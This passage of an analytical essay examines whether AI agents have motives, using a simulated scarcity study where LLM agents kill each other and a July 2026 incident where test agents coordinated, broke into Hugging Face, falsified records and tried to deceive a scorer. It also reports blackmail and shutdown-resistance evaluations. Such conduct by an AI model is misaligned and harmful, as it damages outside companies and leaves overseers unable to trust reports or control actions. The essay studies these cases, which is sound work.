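The researchers checked whether the word "kill" was responsible by replacing "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack". They say the agents behaved in much the same way, but give no figures. They report no version without the sentence about death. Removing it would be the most obvious way to check whether the agents already had a concern for survival or got it from the instructions.

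### A motive, a story or a game

Masumori and Ikegami's explanation is that people's writing is full of reasoning about how to stay alive, and that models learn this reasoning when they learn to predict the text. That seems likely, but it leaves open whether the learned reasoning works as an aim of the agent, part of a character the model is playing, or a sensible guess about an unexplained game.

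If the agent has a survival motive, it represents its own continued existence and acts to secure it. The motive should then affect its behavior whenever it believes it is in danger. The wording of the prompt should matter only if it changes what the agent believes about the danger.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) offers a different account. A language model produces text that would plausibly follow the text it has been given. It plays a helpful assistant if that text describes one, but if the text describes an AI under threat, the model may well play an AI that fights back, since its training text contains *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and many similar stories. Anthropic similarly compares a model after its first stage of training to an author who has to work out what each character believes and wants.

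On this account, the model need not settle on one character in advance. Shanahan and his co-authors compare it to a player of twenty questions who never chooses an object and only makes each answer fit the earlier ones. If the human gives up, the model names an object that fits, and it may name a different one if asked to produce the reply again. An agent in the grid may likewise have no settled attitude to death until it writes one down. The model then has to continue from what it has written, so an agent that has started as a frightened survivor will probably remain one.

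This account was meant for models that had not received further training. All the models in the grid had received it, and Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how well the account fits such models. They also cite evidence that some forms of training on human feedback made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation, but they still think it is a mistake to take the expressed desire literally.

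A third possibility is that the models treated the task as a game and played reasonably. Someone who opens a board game and finds rules about money, bankruptcy and seizing other players' property will try not to go bankrupt, even if the page explaining how to win is missing. Energy is also useful for nearly everything an agent can do in the grid, so a player with no special interest in survival would still collect it.

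These explanations lead to different predictions if someone changes the experiment.

| Change | Survival motive | Familiar story | Sensible play | Did the researchers try it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use bland words for "die" and "kill" but keep the rules | Attacks continue if the agent still understands the danger | Attacks become rarer | Attacks continue | Only for "kill" |
| Keep the rules but describe a community that shares its last food | Attacks continue | Sharing replaces attacks | Attacks continue | No |
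| Tell the agent that it is playing a game | Attacks fall if the agent decides that death isn't real | Attacks rise or fall with the sort of game it brings to mind | Attacks continue | Yes |
| Give the agent a task that requires risking death | The agent protects itself | Depends on whether it plays a hero or a survivor | The agent takes the risk if only the task counts | Yes |

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less under the game prompt because its aggression reflected a real survival instinct rather than strategic play. Their explanation fits the result, but so does the story account, because people write about games differently from how they write about starvation. Sensible play explains the result less well, because the game prompt didn't change the rules. But Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked just as often under the game prompt, as a sensible player would. In the results table,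 Gemini 2.5 Flash went from three attacks to none, although the accompanying text describes the opposite. No single explanation fits all three models well.

In the task that involved risking death, agents were told to fetch treasure from the north of the grid within 20 steps. The route was safe in one version and led through poison in the other, where the prompt included a warning that an agent that stepped in the poison would die soon. GPT-4o followed the instruction every time when the route was safe and a third of the time when it wasn't. The rate fell by the same amount for GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro walked into the poison every time.

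Comparing the two experiments is more informative than either result alone. If a model has a survival motive, it should both fight for energy and avoid poison. GPT-4o did both in most trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half the trials but never refused to enter the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to enter the poison, yet it gave energy away when it was close to starving. One could still attribute a survival motive to either of these last two models, for example by saying that Gemini wants to survive but wants to obey even more. But that explanation was made to fit the results, so it would need a separate test.

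Turning back from the poison is also weaker evidence of a survival motive than it seems. The most obedient agents advanced about 7 squares into the poisoned grid on average, compared with 13 or 14 in the safe one, so they may have died before they reached the treasure. An agent that expected to die on the way might have turned back because it had to stay alive to collect the treasure. It would then have avoided death as a means of completing the task.

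### Two unknowns and one action

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind explain why such results are so hard to interpret in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They were looking for ways to detect strategic deception, which means causing a false belief in order to achieve something. Following Dennett's approach to belief and desire, they observe that if we know any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often work out the third. We usually have a good idea of what animals want, because most want to eat, mate, escape and win fights. So when a dog creeps towards an unattended sandwich, we can infer that it believes nobody is watching.

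With a language model, we often know only the action. GPT-4o may have attacked because it wanted to survive and believed it was in danger. It may have wanted to continue a story well and believed it was writing fiction. Or it may have wanted to please whoever wrote the prompt and believed that person wanted a fight. Each pair of belief and desire leads to the same attack, so we can't tell from the attack which pair is correct. The problem is old, and Smith and his co-authors accept that even a person's beliefs may not have one exact description. But with people we can at least rely on the many needs we share.

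An agent's written thoughts are limited evidence of its motives, because they are part of the same performance. A model playing a frightened survivor will write frightened thoughts. Smith and colleagues add that saying and doing are not clearly distinct for a model that only converses. If a person says he trusts a bridge but refuses to cross it, his refusal suggests that he doesn't trust it, whereas the model can only produce more text. They think agents that take actions may therefore be easier to study. The grid provides a limited form of action, since an attack there removes another agent, although the model still makes the attack by filling in a line of text.

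Researchers have methods for narrowing down the possibilities. In one scenario from an existing honesty test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a secret agent who has to answer the President's questions about a security breach. Gemini gave a false answer and, as in a novel, described its own rigid posture and steady voice. When the researchers gave Gemini scenarios from this test and then told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it nearly always went back to being Gemini. But when they had told it in a plain, believable prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to persuade otherwise. They suspect that the plain prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, whereas the secret-agent prompt only gave it a part to play.

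Someone could do the same in the grid by stopping an agent just before an attack and telling it that the role-play was over. If it promptly dropped the subject of survival, that would favour the story explanation. If it kept pleading for energy, it might believe the danger was real, or it might have taken the interruption as part of the story. One answer wouldn't settle the matter, but we would learn much more from a few hundred, with different wordings and threats, than from six trials.

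### Lessons from signing apes

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticised the wider field that such experiments belong to in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They reviewed studies of AI "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want the system to have. They thought the field was repeating mistakes that psychologists had made with apes fifty years earlier.

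In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as a child and taught her 132 signs from American Sign Language. When Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and many people thought she had invented a new expression. Other researchers made similar claims about a gorilla called Koko. Herbert Terrace hoped for similar results with his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He recorded the lessons and counted the signs, and the recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", at 16 signs, was a repeated request for an orange. He might simply have learned that signing a lot brought food.

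Summerfield and his colleagues criticize the research on scheming. They say that much of it relies on anecdotes, many studies lack a proper comparison, few explain what would count as scheming, and researchers often attribute more to the models than their results support. They add that some studies are much better, and that they want the risk studied properly because it may be serious.

A popular anecdote about GPT-4 has been embellished in retelling. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari said on television that GPT-4, unable to solve a CAPTCHA, had gone to a website for hiring people to do jobs. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing, because GPT-4 couldn't browse. No outsider has seen the full exchange, so we don't know how much help GPT-4 had when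 it then told the worker that it was blind.

The scarcity study avoids some of these faults. Masumori and Ikegami counted attacks and gifts, compared eight models and varied the prompt. But their prompts may have cued the models, much as Nim's trainers cued him. If a model is told about dying and killing and then asked for its feelings, a dramatic answer may reflect the question as much as the model. The phrase "genuine survival instincts" is also too strong for a handful of trials.

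Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to a skilled actor. An actor who plays a gangster may threaten people on stage, but we can't conclude from this that he wants to hurt anyone, or predict what he'll do on the way home. The comparison is a good reason not to infer a lasting motive from one scenario. It is less reassuring when the model's actions have real effects, such as moving money, as Shanahan and colleagues themselves point out. Learning that a swindler was only a role does little to help a person who has sent him real money, and the same would be true for the victims of an attack such as the one on Hugging Face in 2026.

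Researchers who build these tests have also defended them. Aengus Lynch led an Anthropic study in which models threatened to reveal a fictional employee's affair. His team removed the harmless options one at a time until blackmail looked like the best way for the model to avoid replacement. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, he said the purpose was to show people what the danger looks like, and that the model could always have accepted being replaced. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do. Researchers also need situations they haven't arranged to produce the result if they want to learn what a model tends to do, which is what a motive should help us predict. Harry Mayne of Oxford University told Transformer that scheming requires intent, and that the model has to act of its own accord.

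Whether a model accepts being shut down can depend on how clear its instructions are. In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risky AI behaviour, had models work through maths problems and told them partway through that they would be shut down. Some models sometimes prevented the shutdown, in certain cases despite an explicit instruction to allow it. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions changed the result, which suggests that some of the resistance came from uncertainty about whether finishing the problems or accepting the shutdown mattered more. Summerfield and colleagues propose comparing such cases with harmless ones. For example, a model instructed to recommend one dessert may waver if it learns that another is better. We may need a survival motive to explain resistance to shutdown if it is much more common than wavering about desserts, but not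 if the two are equally common.

### The case for real beliefs and desires

None of this shows that language models lack beliefs and desires. Dung and Thormann (2026) call people "inflationists" if they think that mental states play a key role in explaining what the models can do. Role-playing only partly explains how an agent finds food, remembers where it was and bargains with its neighbours, because a model has to keep track of where the food is to play a competent forager for 200 steps.

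Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that there is already strong evidence for inner representations. In one of their main examples, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or any image of the board. The model usually produced legal moves. A probe of its internal activity identified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 percent. The model also played well from opening moves that the researchers had left out of its training, which would be difficult if it had only memorised games. It had been trained to predict the next move, and representing the board was a good way to do that.

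Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about desires, because a desire has to guide action as well as represent something. The best evidence for desires comes from programming agents, which can divide a large job into parts, write the code, test it and change their plan when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent wants the program to work. But the user supplies the goal, many agents remember nothing between sessions, and a small change in a prompt can produce very different behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious problem, since a desire that disappears when someone rewords a sentence explains very little.

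Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Perhaps each session is a separate agent with its own desires, so that a session about chess wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry. Or perhaps one stable desire, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different behaviour. In the grid, the first reply would mean that a GPT-4o agent under the standard prompt might really want to survive, while one that has read that it is in a game might not. Some of the agents GPT-4o runs would then have a survival motive, but GPT-4o itself would have no survival instinct. On the second reply, GPT-4o wants to please whoever wrote the prompt, and it kills because it guesses that this will please them. More tests with different prompts could help to decide between the replies, and they say the question of desires is still open.

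The two sides are closer than they first appear. Shanahan, in *Large Language Models*, a summary of his research, says that the obstacles to literally attributing beliefs to these systems aren't permanent, and that various changes to the systems could gradually make it legitimate. He recommends caution in the meantime, which is sensible if it applies equally to denials. The claim that a model is only playing a part is also about what goes on inside it, which the scarcity study didn't examine.

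### What an attack gains

The agents compete for units of energy that exist only in the simulation. When one kills another, the victim loses its energy and its place on the grid. Nobody outside the simulation loses anything, apart from what the researchers pay to run each step. Unlike most of the losers in these cases, the victim runs on the same model as its killer.

Blind selection produced the parasites in Tierra, but it can't have produced the killings in the experiment with two agents, because an agent with 20 units of energy can't reproduce. Some of the attacks don't look like simple reflexes either, since the agents wrote out their reasons first. If that reasoning guided the attack, the killer was a deliberately successful optimiser, at least for a few steps. The researchers didn't check whether it did. They could have adapted the method Fish and colleagues used on pricing models,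 replacing an agent's notes about survival with notes about friendship and seeing whether it still attacked.

The assumption that an agent wants to survive predicts GPT-4o's behaviour fairly well in both experiments, but it predicts the other models' behaviour badly. One could reasonably expect another GPT-4o agent to fight for energy under the same prompt, but not expect GPT-4o to protect itself in an office or a hospital. Anyone who wanted fewer killings could start by changing the instructions, which is easy to try and might work whichever explanation is right.

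It is hard to say whether the extra energy benefits the killer. If the model is only playing a survivor, it gains nothing from surviving, just as an actor playing Macbeth doesn't become a king. If each session is an agent that really wants to survive, a desire-based theory of welfare implies that the energy benefits it a little, for about 20 steps. But its victim presumably wanted to survive too, so the theory gives us no reason to think the killing did more good than harm. It is also unclear what the killer would have preserved. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a character bent on survival might try to save the computers it runs on, the current conversation or a record from which someone could restart it. The death of an agent in the grid doesn't change the model itself.

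## The Hugging Face attack: how investigators inferred the agents' motives

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the agents in the simulated grid, which could harm only one another, these agents attacked a real company. Investigators could read the agents' reasoning and tens of thousands of their messages to one another. ROME's developers, by contrast, had records of what their agent did but little evidence of why.

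OpenAI was running a security test called ExploitGym. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the weakness didn't lead to the flag. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. On July 8, some of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 agents used the main message board over the next five days. About 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face, which ended on July 13. They gained control of part of Hugging Face's systems and copied four private collections of code. Nearly all the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. About 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly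 available.

OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents were trying to do.

### The agents already had the answers

OpenAI's first statement called the models "hyperfocused" on the test, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Early accounts assumed that the agents had gone to Hugging Face to steal the answers. This was a sensible guess, since agents so focused on a test would probably want its answers.

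But according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the agents already had a method, developed within four hours, that would give them the flag, or answer, for any task in the test. They didn't simply submit the flags, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read the record of each agent's actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness.

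The agents called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag by the wrong route. They sometimes warned new arrivals not to look at their flags. Many agents also reasoned that they should avoid looking, though an agent that only wanted the answer would have looked.

The order of events also counts against the first explanation. The agents already had their method when they began searching for a way into Hugging Face on the morning of July 9. One agent had noticed a restricted dataset there that contained another model's attempts at a similar test. The attack began in earnest on July 11. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly hoped to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

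The briefly trained mice worked much less once they had drunk their fill. The agents kept working even though they had access to all the flags they could use, so most of them can't have been after the flags alone.

OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day as the investigators' account, still describes the agents as looking for solutions. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as an answer. A flag is the final piece of data, whereas a worked solution shows how to get it. An agent that expected the scorer to read its record might well want a worked solution, because it would need to show a believable route to the flag. Many of the agents were confident that their tasks were impossible, and an impossible task had no genuine solution to steal.

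### A hundred agents and their reasons

To find out why agents joined the attack, Wijk and colleagues chose the 100 that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of July 11. They had an AI model read the transcripts and label each reason an agent gave. An agent could have several labels.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
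| Find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the first two labels, so the counts alone give little reason to favour one over the other. The model also labelled each agent with a main reason, which was the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 percent. Wijk and colleagues thought these two reasons were often hard to tell apart, and they didn't have time to check the labels in detail.

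The hundred agents were also less independent than a hundred human witnesses would be. Most of them ran on the same model and read the same message board, so they may have repeated one another's reasons. The investigators made this problem worse by choosing agents that joined in a single hour. If they had also sampled agents that joined earlier, or that used the board but never joined, they could have seen whether the reasons changed as the idea spread.

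Some agents had only a vague idea of why the attack would help. One of its main coordinators wrote that Hugging Face might hold records of earlier attempts at the coordinator's task, that even failed attempts could contain something new, and that it had enough budget left to help others. This is more like a search for anything useful than a plan to learn how the scorer worked.

The coverage of the evidence is better than the labelling. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that wrote them. They found the exact action that produced the message in 93 cases and probably identified the right agent in six more. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the main board, although some transcripts had gaps.

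The investigators also considered whether the agents had thought the attack was part of the test. They searched between 10 and 30 transcripts and found agents writing that they were doing something nobody had intended, but none that decided the attack was allowed. One described its actions as "outside intended scope" but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. In a few cases, ethical doubts changed an agent's behavior. One refused to take part in the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it regarded this as manipulating a person.

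### Six days on site

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, which ended on July 13, and could remove any information that wasn't already public. It also limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, so many of the published examples are paraphrases. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

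The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They admit that this affected some of their judgments during drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. One agent, for example, had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the model's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no specific case in which the model lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

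This could especially distort the findings about motive. A reader sympathetic to the agents may see teamwork and good reasons where a more sceptical reader would see confusion. To measure the problem inexpensively, people could label a few dozen of the same transcripts without seeing the model's labels. Another company's model could then label the full set.

The agents had also tampered with the evidence, falsifying entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts. The falsifications that investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find. When agents wrote about altering their records, they consistently wrote about deceiving the automated scorer, and only rarely and weakly about hiding from people.

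### Sacrifice and self-preservation

Some agents agreed to experiments that could end their own runs or ruin their tasks. One experiment could show how the scorer worked only after the agent had submitted its task and stopped running, so that agent would never see the result. Others tested whether a damaged task would reset itself. If it didn't, the agent would have no way to complete it. One agent received permission on the condition that it accept "permadeath", a video game term for a death the player can't undo.

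An agent with a strong desire to keep running should refuse requests to end its run. But an agent called EARLY[big] agreed to end its run with a very large part of its budget left. This is good evidence against self-preservation as its main motive, and against the idea that the agents were competing with one another for scores.

It is weaker evidence of generosity. EARLY[big] was already poisoned and thought its own chances might be close to zero, so it may have seen little to lose in ending its run. Other volunteers were almost out of budget. Agent 49903, which first proposed testing the scorer this way, still had something to lose when its turn came. It withdrew after estimating that a planned experiment might carry a risk of more than 20 percent and had less than a 5 percent chance of being useful. So some agents put their own score first and helped the others when doing so risked little.

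Agents also pressured one another. KAM1196A promised to take part in a risky experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it to keep its word, arguing that KAM1196A was poisoned anyway and that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A wrote that its gut told it not to waste its remaining budget, but finally decided that the sacrifice was rational. The investigators couldn't confirm that it went through with the experiment.

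The agents generally shared what they found without asking for anything in return, and the investigators noticed none leaving the common work to others. But some agents may have been following orders. A single coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received an assignment that could be traced to it. OpenAI had also trained its models to work with other agents when they had a special tool for this. An agent that treats another agent's message as an instruction may obey it without caring whether the sender succeeds.

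This makes it harder to say what had the motive. We can attribute one to a particular agent because its reasoning and its actions fit together over hours or days. Saying that the whole board wanted something is a further claim, and commentators have given it a lot of attention. Rao's *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* recounts that some described a machine civilisation and others an ordinary security failure. The agents sometimes overwrote one another's work and argued about it. We can explain most of what the board did by supposing that many agents had similar aims and shared information, without supposing that the board had an aim of its own.

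### Resources or a passing score?

Two thirds of the sampled agents wanted shared infrastructure or login details. This looks like the resource-seeking that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Unlike a chess program, these agents met the conditions, since they could represent the resources, work out how the resources might help and find ways to get them.

In most cases, though, they seem to have wanted the resources to pass the test. The coordinating agent hoped Hugging Face hosted the programs the agents had to attack, because then it could replace them with easier ones. The agents it sent to look found no connection, and it then seemed to lose interest. A system that wanted control of computers for its own sake would have had less reason to do so, since Hugging Face's machines were still valuable. But the coordinator's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may instead have run out of budget.

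Other evidence is harder to explain this way. Some agents wanted to increase the group's general abilities without any particular use in mind, as people save money before they know what they will spend it on. On July 13, after most of the leading agents had stopped running, the remaining ones gained more control over one of OpenAI's internal systems. Wijk and colleagues don't know how the agents used that control, or whether they used it at all. Agents compromised more of OpenAI's systems after that date, but OpenAI had placed those events outside the investigation. Those events are the next place to look for evidence of whether the agents ever sought resources for their own sake.

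Even "a passing score" is a little too simple as an account of what the agents wanted, because a poisoned agent that believed it could no longer pass might still work for days. "They wanted agents on the board to pass" fits these cases better. It also explains why the agents looked for one method that would work for everybody. But it fits less well with 49903's decision to protect its own score, and with the 44 agents that were partly just exploring.

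### What would have made them stop?

The claim that the agents wanted to learn how they would be scored has two advantages. It briefly summarises much of their behaviour, and it implies a testable counterfactual, that the agents would have stopped if they had known how the scoring worked.

Dennett's account of patterns also relies on compression. Listing what 700 agents did would take thousands of pages, but someone who supposes that they wanted to learn how the scorer worked can predict much of it and explain why they avoided looking at their own flags. The pattern can be real even though some agents don't fit it, as with Dennett's imperfect rows of dots. But a description can be short because it leaves out too much, so the counterfactual matters more.

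According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI hadn't set up the check that the agents feared. Any agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag. So if the agents had known how the scoring worked, and wanted to pass, they would have had no further use for Hugging Face.

If a strict scorer had existed, however, full knowledge of it wouldn't necessarily have stopped the agents. They might have stopped looking for information and started using what they had learned to deceive the scorer. They sought knowledge as a means to an end, so whether gaining it would have ended the project depends on what they learned. The counterfactual therefore works best as a claim about the test that OpenAI actually ran.

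The agents' mistake also helps to show that they were acting on an internal representation. There was no strict scorer to cause their behaviour, but their belief in one explains why they kept working when they could have passed at once. Similarly, a person who hides from a burglar who isn't there gives evidence that she believes there is one. The alternative explanation, that training had taught the agents to hide shortcuts from whatever was marking them in any test, wouldn't easily explain why they treated a flag as safe to submit in one case and useless in another, depending on how an agent had come to see it.

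Nobody has reported an experiment that tests the counterfactual directly. Researchers could put agents in a sealed copy of the test, with no outside company to attack, and give them the method for producing flags. They could tell one group that the scorer checks only the flag, tell another that it reads the whole record, and tell a third nothing. If the agents want a passing score, those in the first group should submit their flags promptly. If they have a habit of probing whatever systems they can reach, they should keep probing much as before. If they also want to help other agents, they should post what they were told about the scorer on the board before they submit.

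An agent stops running once it has submitted its work, so researchers would learn little from seeing that it stopped. They would need to look at what it did in the hours beforehand, when it could have submitted but still had budget left.

The main obstacle is that OpenAI has shut down the model that drove most of the attack and blocked access to it. The investigators couldn't question it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. They could test GPT-5.6 Sol instead, but that model supplied one agent in twenty, so the results might not hold for the other agents.

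### Reading the agents' reasoning

Much of the case about motive rests on the agents' chains of thought, but a model's written reasons can leave out something that changed its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models questions with hints about the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time.

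That experiment used single questions, where a hint can affect a model's answer without the model mentioning it. It is harder for agents to leave a plan mostly unwritten when they work on it for days, give parts of it to other agents and change it when a test fails. The agents' reasoning also described conduct that they knew was wrong, so they weren't simply trying to make themselves look good. According to OpenAI, the models were highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the scorer.

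Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that planned to alter their reasoning to fool the scorer, and found no evidence of this. The agents seemed to assume that the scorer would read their actions and ignore their thoughts. The investigators don't know why, but point out that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. If a company rewarded models for harmless-looking reasoning, the models might learn to produce it without changing their behavior, which would make their reasoning much poorer evidence of their motives.

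The written reasons are more convincing where the agents' actions support them. Agents wrote that they were afraid of being poisoned, and they avoided seeing their flags. They wrote that they wanted to know about the scorer, and they gave up chances to pass in order to find out. Where there is only text, as when an agent wrote that it would do something for its intellectual value, the phrase may just be what a curious researcher would write. Smith and colleagues' warning about models that play a part applies here. It is also risky to infer much from what the agents left out. Only a handful raised the idea of alerting a human, and none did it, but we can't tell whether the rest rejected the idea or never thought of it.

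Fish and colleagues' method of replacing a model's notes would provide stronger evidence. Researchers could return to a recorded run just before an agent joined the attack and replace its note that the scorer reads everything with a note that the scorer checks only the flag. If the agent then submitted its flag, the belief in its original note very probably helped cause it to join the attack. Researchers would also need to insert an unrelated note in other runs, to check that the interruption itself hadn't changed the agent's plans.

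### Trained not to give up

One might explain the attack by how OpenAI had trained the models, without mentioning motives. The programmer Willison (2026) suspected in early August that training was key to what went wrong, because the first trouble occurred in May while OpenAI was training a new model. OpenAI's report, quoted by CyberScoop, describes the main model as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work".

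There is good evidence that agents used the message board mostly when they couldn't pass a task in the intended way and kept looking for another way. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board when they had a larger allowance for reasoning. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

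Training had also rewarded some of the conduct itself. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI's review found that such cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of those runs, agents also learned to share information through unintended channels, and the more serious cases became much more frequent.

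All this makes it quite plausible that a trained habit led the agents to explore their surroundings, contact one another and keep trying. Such a habit explains what they did next less well. A persistent agent with a correct flag might keep submitting it or keep looking for a legitimate solution. To predict that it would investigate the scorer instead, we have to mention what it believed about the scorer and what it wanted from it. The agents also dropped methods that failed and compared the risks of those that remained, unlike the mice with the lever and the CoinRun agent.

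So explaining the agents' persistence is different from identifying their motive. Training may explain why they had an aim and pursued it so stubbornly, just as evolution explains why a thief can plan, but the aim explains why they went to Hugging Face and not somewhere else. The investigators weren't allowed to study how the behaviour arose in training, so they couldn't say how much of it was habit. It seems likely that habit and planning were mixed. For example, an agent might join the board out of habit and then plan carefully once there.

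When OpenAI later tested models with the instructions and software it uses in its public coding product, their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1 percent of its previous level in preliminary experiments. The drop fits a habit that depends on familiar cues, like eating stale popcorn only in a cinema, but it also fits an agent that wants to pass and gives more weight to clear rules when it has them. To test which explanation is right, OpenAI could change the software and the instructions one at a time. If clear rules alone stopped an agent, and its reasoning showed that it had considered them, habit would be the less likely explanation.

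### What the attack gained

Hugging Face lost control of some of its systems, and some of its private code was exposed. It had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace the exposed login details and hire outside specialists, according to Memorandum. This harm doesn't depend on what the agents wanted. The motive matters more for preventing the next attack. Better protection for answer keys would help if the agents wanted answers, but it would have done little against agents that already had them. Removing impossible tasks and telling agents plainly how they will be scored might have prevented much of the trouble, although a company can't rely on agents believing what it tells them.

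The agents represented outcomes and chose actions to bring them about, so many of them broke into Hugging Face deliberately. They were much less successful at getting what they apparently wanted. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that, by July 13, the agents had worked out a general way to deceive the scorer. Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on July 12 and probably never had a chance to submit their work. The investigators don't know why they stopped.

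On a desire-based theory of welfare, an agent that really wanted to pass would have been better off submitting its flag on the first night. The attack may therefore have been bad for some of the agents as well as for Hugging Face, since those agents spent days trying to deceive a scorer that didn't exist and ended without the score they could have had.

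## The dispute over "rogue" AI: does wanting require consciousness?

From August to November 2026, the attack on Hugging Face was the main example in a public argument about whether AI systems want anything. Investigators had explained the attack in terms of what the agents were trying to do, and headline writers called them "rogue". Critics replied that software without consciousness has no aims, and that talk of its motives frightens the public or shields the company that built it.

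People attribute motives to a system for at least four purposes: to predict what it will do, to explain what it did, to blame it, or to decide whether its own interests matter. Much of the argument went wrong because someone settled whether motives could be attributed for one purpose and assumed that this settled it for the others.

### What Gowers means by "want"

In January 2025 the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who doesn't claim to be an expert on AI, recorded a conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. The recording has never been released. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls arguing mainly that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone, and doubting that it had any. He now places his old objections in "layer 1", meaning the arguments that come to mind first and already have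 standard answers.

Cheung's *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means* quotes Gowers's later definition of wanting: "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims". Gowers says that AI systems behave this way because of their training, and that he isn't talking about felt urges. He puts the probability that AI has wants in this sense at "basically 100%", and thinks the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents have put the matter beyond reasonable doubt.

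This is close to the predictive sense of wanting. Cheung compares it to saying that a cat scratching at the door wants to come in, which we say without asking what the cat feels. AI researchers have long treated other mental words the same way. One critic complains in *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI* that they equate intelligence entirely with intelligent behaviour. The critic quotes Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who in 1976 measured a system's intelligence by its ability to achieve stated ends despite difficulties.

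Gowers's definition depends almost entirely on the word "reasonable". It would be odd to conclude that a river wants to reach the sea because it goes round every hill in its way. Under Dennett's criterion, it is reasonable to attribute an aim if doing so helps us predict behaviour that we couldn't easily predict otherwise. We need only gravity and a map to predict a river's course. The Hugging Face agents pass this test fairly well, because their supposed aim of satisfying a strict scorer explains why they refused to look at answers they could have had.

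Even then, we can't work out what a system wants from the definition. Cheung suggests that a model trained with a reward is built to be very good at getting the reward, and so wants it. But the CoinRun agent, which was rewarded only for collecting coins, ran past the coin when researchers moved it. Someone can be nearly certain that a trained system has an aim and still be wrong about what it is.

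That matters for the calculation in which Gowers uses his definition. As Cheung summarises it, the probability that AI causes human extinction is

P(W) × P(K | W) × P(A | K, W)

where W stands for AI having wants, K for its wanting to kill us, and A for its having the means to do so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that P(W) is 1 on Gowers's broad definition, that one chance in ten remains that such an AI would want to kill us, and that it would then succeed half the time. The result is 5 percent. Someone else might count only stable aims that persist from one situation to another as wants, and put P(W) at 0.5. If only systems with stable aims could want to kill us, her figure for P(K | W) has to be 0.2, and she also gets 5 percent.

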